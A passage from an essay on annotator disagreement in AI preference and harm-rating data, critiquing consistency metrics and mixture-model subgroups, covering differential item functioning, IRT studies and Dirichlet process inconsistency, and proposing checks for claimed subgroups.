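The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically too permissive, and that removing them changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

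The ratio, though, measures how much people's scores vary across different requests on the same theme, not whether they repeat their judgements. A theme could include questions about the legal steps for buying a gun and about buying one on the black market. A careful annotator who scores these 0 and 100 will have a higher ratio than one who scores both 70.

The scale's upper limit can also make strict annotators look more consistent than others. Suppose 11 requests deserve scores of 0, 10, 20 and so on to 100, and the five worst belong to one theme. An annotator who gives these scores has a ratio of 0.23. A stricter annotator adds 40 points to every score but can't go above 100, so all five requests in the theme get 100 and the ratio is zero. The stricter annotator has the lower ratio even though both are perfectly consistent. This effect could explain part of the correlation, because dividing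 by each annotator's own variance doesn't remove it.

The 18.6% is doubtful too. The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, changed when only the more consistent half of annotators counted. Another 11 changed when only the less consistent half counted. The total is 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% seems to add the results of two opposite filters.

Many verdicts in PluriHarms were also easy to change, because Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of requests in the middle three of their 11 levels of harm, and each simulated verdict came from only five annotators. The changes show that it matters who judges a borderline request, but not that the excluded annotators lacked preferences, since they may have been more lenient.

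### Would a better noise model be enough?

One objection to the four categories is that statisticians can already model unreliable labels. A Bradley-Terry model can have a separate slope for each annotator, and a hierarchical model can let some items be noisier than others. On this view, non-attitudes and constructed preferences are just more kinds of noise to estimate.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories require different actions. A developer can't determine from a noise parameter whether to discard a label, rewrite the question or train a separate model for a minority. This is a good reply because the same inconsistency could come from a confusing question or from people who don't care about the answer.

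They also argue that standard noise models can't easily handle errors that lean towards permissive judgements. This argument is less convincing, even if the errors do lean that way, because Mignemi and Manolopoulou's mixture gives each component its own severity and reliability. It can therefore represent a group of annotators who are both lenient and erratic.

### Different readings of the same word

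Repeating questions can't reveal whether annotators interpret them differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If each applies their own reading consistently, a grouping model would put them in separate groups and the disagreement-gap formula would count their differences as stable, even though they may all want the same things from a chatbot.

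Developers often make this confusion more likely. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many projects deliberately leave the criteria vague, especially when the annotators are experts, so that the reward model can learn what the annotators care about. But experts also take shortcuts when they judge citations, and several who use the same shortcut will look like a group with a shared taste.

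*Differential item functioning* (DIF) analysis can detect when groups of annotators interpret the same question differently. It comes from educational testing, where it finds exam questions that equally able students from different groups answer correctly at different rates. ("Item" here means a question on the form, not the thing being judged.) Suppose annotators say whether each chatbot answer is accurate, warm and helpful. Two groups agree that certain answers are warm but inaccurate, yet 70% of one group and only 20% of the other call those answers helpful. Since the groups see the same qualities in the answers, the difference must lie in how they use the word "helpful".

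Related methods can test whether annotators respond differently to particular kinds of content. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used a dataset in which about 10,000 people had answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or violent. Their basic model was:

log-odds of choosing the next category up = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − annotator's threshold − category's difficulty

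They estimated each annotator's threshold twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. If annotators differed only in general strictness, each annotator's two thresholds would be about the same. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful category were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for equally hateful comments about white people. For the typical white annotator, they were 0.97 times as high. The two groups overlapped widely, and most individual annotators showed no clear difference. Krippendorff's alpha was similar within each group and for everyone together, so an agreement index would not have revealed the pattern.

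Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the same ten questions to compare nine AI models with human annotators. They added an adjustment for every combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were generally less ready to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. The paper concluded from the largest disagreements that the models applied the severe questions more literally than people do, and the overall label more broadly.

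High agreement did not guarantee that a question worked properly. On the question about violence, the AI models had an alpha of 0.758, but the five response categories were out of order. Some middle categories were not the most likely response at any level of hatefulness, so the scale had fewer than five useful categories.

DIF analysis needs several questions about each answer, including some that all groups understand in the same way, so a single choice between A and B isn't enough. DIF analysis also can't prove that a difference is only about meaning. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that annotators' response patterns varied with age and personality, but cautions that these patterns don't directly reveal how people's beliefs about hate speech differ. A developer could define "helpful" precisely and ask again, then separately ask which answer each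 person would rather receive. If the groups agree on the first question but not the second, they probably differ in taste as well as in how they had read the word.

### Groups that the mixture invents

A mixture model can also find groups when every label is sincere and everyone reads the question the same way. Suppose annotators' harshness follows an exponential distribution, with most people near the lenient end and a long tail of harsher ones. There is only one group, but a single bell curve fits it badly. Two fit much better, for instance one with 60% of annotators centred on 0.45 and one with 40% centred on 1.85. A developer might call these the "normal" and "harsh" groups.

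More data makes this mistake more likely. If the developer could measure harshness exactly, the second curve would raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 0.25 per annotator, or about 25 for 100 annotators. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, requires an improvement of only 6.9 to justify the three extra parameters. The gain grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while the required improvement grows only logarithmically.

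Dirichlet process mixtures have a further problem even when the components have the right shape. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that for both Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor process mixtures, the posterior for the number of groups does not settle on the true number, however much data there is. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), they fitted a mixture of normal distributions with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. As the data increased, the posterior probability that there was only one group went to zero.

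The Pólya urn gives a rough idea of why. Before any data are seen, the odds that exactly one of the n annotators is alone, whichever one it is, against all n being together are αn/(n − 1), which is close to the concentration parameter α for large n. Giving one person their own group makes the data somewhat less likely if that person is near the centre and more likely if they are far from it. Averaged over many people from a single group, these effects roughly cancel, so the odds stay near α however many annotators there are. If α is 1, it is about as likely that one person is alone as that everyone is together, and splits that separate two or three people add to the probability of more than one group.

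By the same calculation, the odds that one person is alone are about 0.1 if α is 0.1 and 10 if α is 10. The choice of α can therefore determine whether a developer reports a single group. Many analysts, including Mignemi and Manolopoulou, give α a prior and estimate it from the data. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that Miller and Harrison's theorem doesn't cover this case, although they suspected that the result would still hold. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) proves that, for certain kinds of mixture, estimating α can lead to the correct number of groups.

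Another option is a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, which finds the true number with enough data if the components have the right shape and the mixture is identifiable. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends Miller and Harrison's negative result to several other Bayesian mixtures, so switching models doesn't always help. None of these guarantees apply when a developer fits bell curves to a skewed group.

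The surplus groups in a Dirichlet process mixture tend to be small, so they hardly change the estimated distribution of severity, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate reward model for one or two people. Splitting a skewed group is more dangerous because it can produce two large, plausible groups.

### Checking a claimed subgroup

A developer who finds a subgroup should test it in several ways, because each false explanation passes some of the tests:

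| Source of the "subgroup" | Predicts members' other labels? | Do members repeat their answers? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | no | no | either of these tests |
| A shared shortcut, such as picking the longer answer | yes | yes | pairs of equal length |
| A different reading of the question | yes | yes | DIF analysis or interviews |
| One skewed group cut in two | yes | yes | a model with a single skewed group |
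| Different values | yes | yes | — |

**Held-out prediction.** The developer can form the groups from some of each annotator's labels, then check how well the groups predict the rest. In the lending example, always predicting the majority's choice between the blunt and gentle answers is right 56% of the time. Knowing whether an annotator belongs to the direct group or the tactful one raises this to 80%. For groups that differ in severity, the mixture should also predict better than a single skewed distribution. If it doesn't, the groups may only be two ends of a continuous range.

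The groups should reappear when the developer refits the model to a random half of the annotators, or with different priors on the concentration parameter and the base measure. The conflicting Matura analyses show how easily the number of groups can change with the sample and the model. Trying components with a different shape is also worthwhile, because changing the priors alone may not remove a false split in a skewed group.

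**Repeated items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while two annotators' ratings of overall similarity differed by more than a point 22% of the time, so some of the disagreement between annotators was probably stable. Repeats can also show which labels to leave out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on choices that people had called "much better", because their "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent.

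Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria and reached their judgements. The developer should include people from each supposed group and ask them about the same items, preferably ones the groups disagree on. People can't always explain their choices accurately, but they can often say what they took a word to mean.

Cucco and colleagues found two groups among ten annotators of racist comments, but the split has passed only some of these tests. Both groups contain strict and lenient annotators, so severity alone does not explain the split. Cucco and colleagues did not report how well a single scale would predict the labels, nor did they report any repeated items or interviews. They acknowledge that their model treats every label as a genuine judgement.

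Their data would allow some of the missing checks. Every annotator labelled every comment, so it would be easy to fit the model separately to two random halves of the comments and see whether it groups the same people together both times. The annotators also judged each comment on dimensions other than racism. If the two groups agree on those dimensions but not on which comments are racist, they may simply define racism differently, since they had little training.
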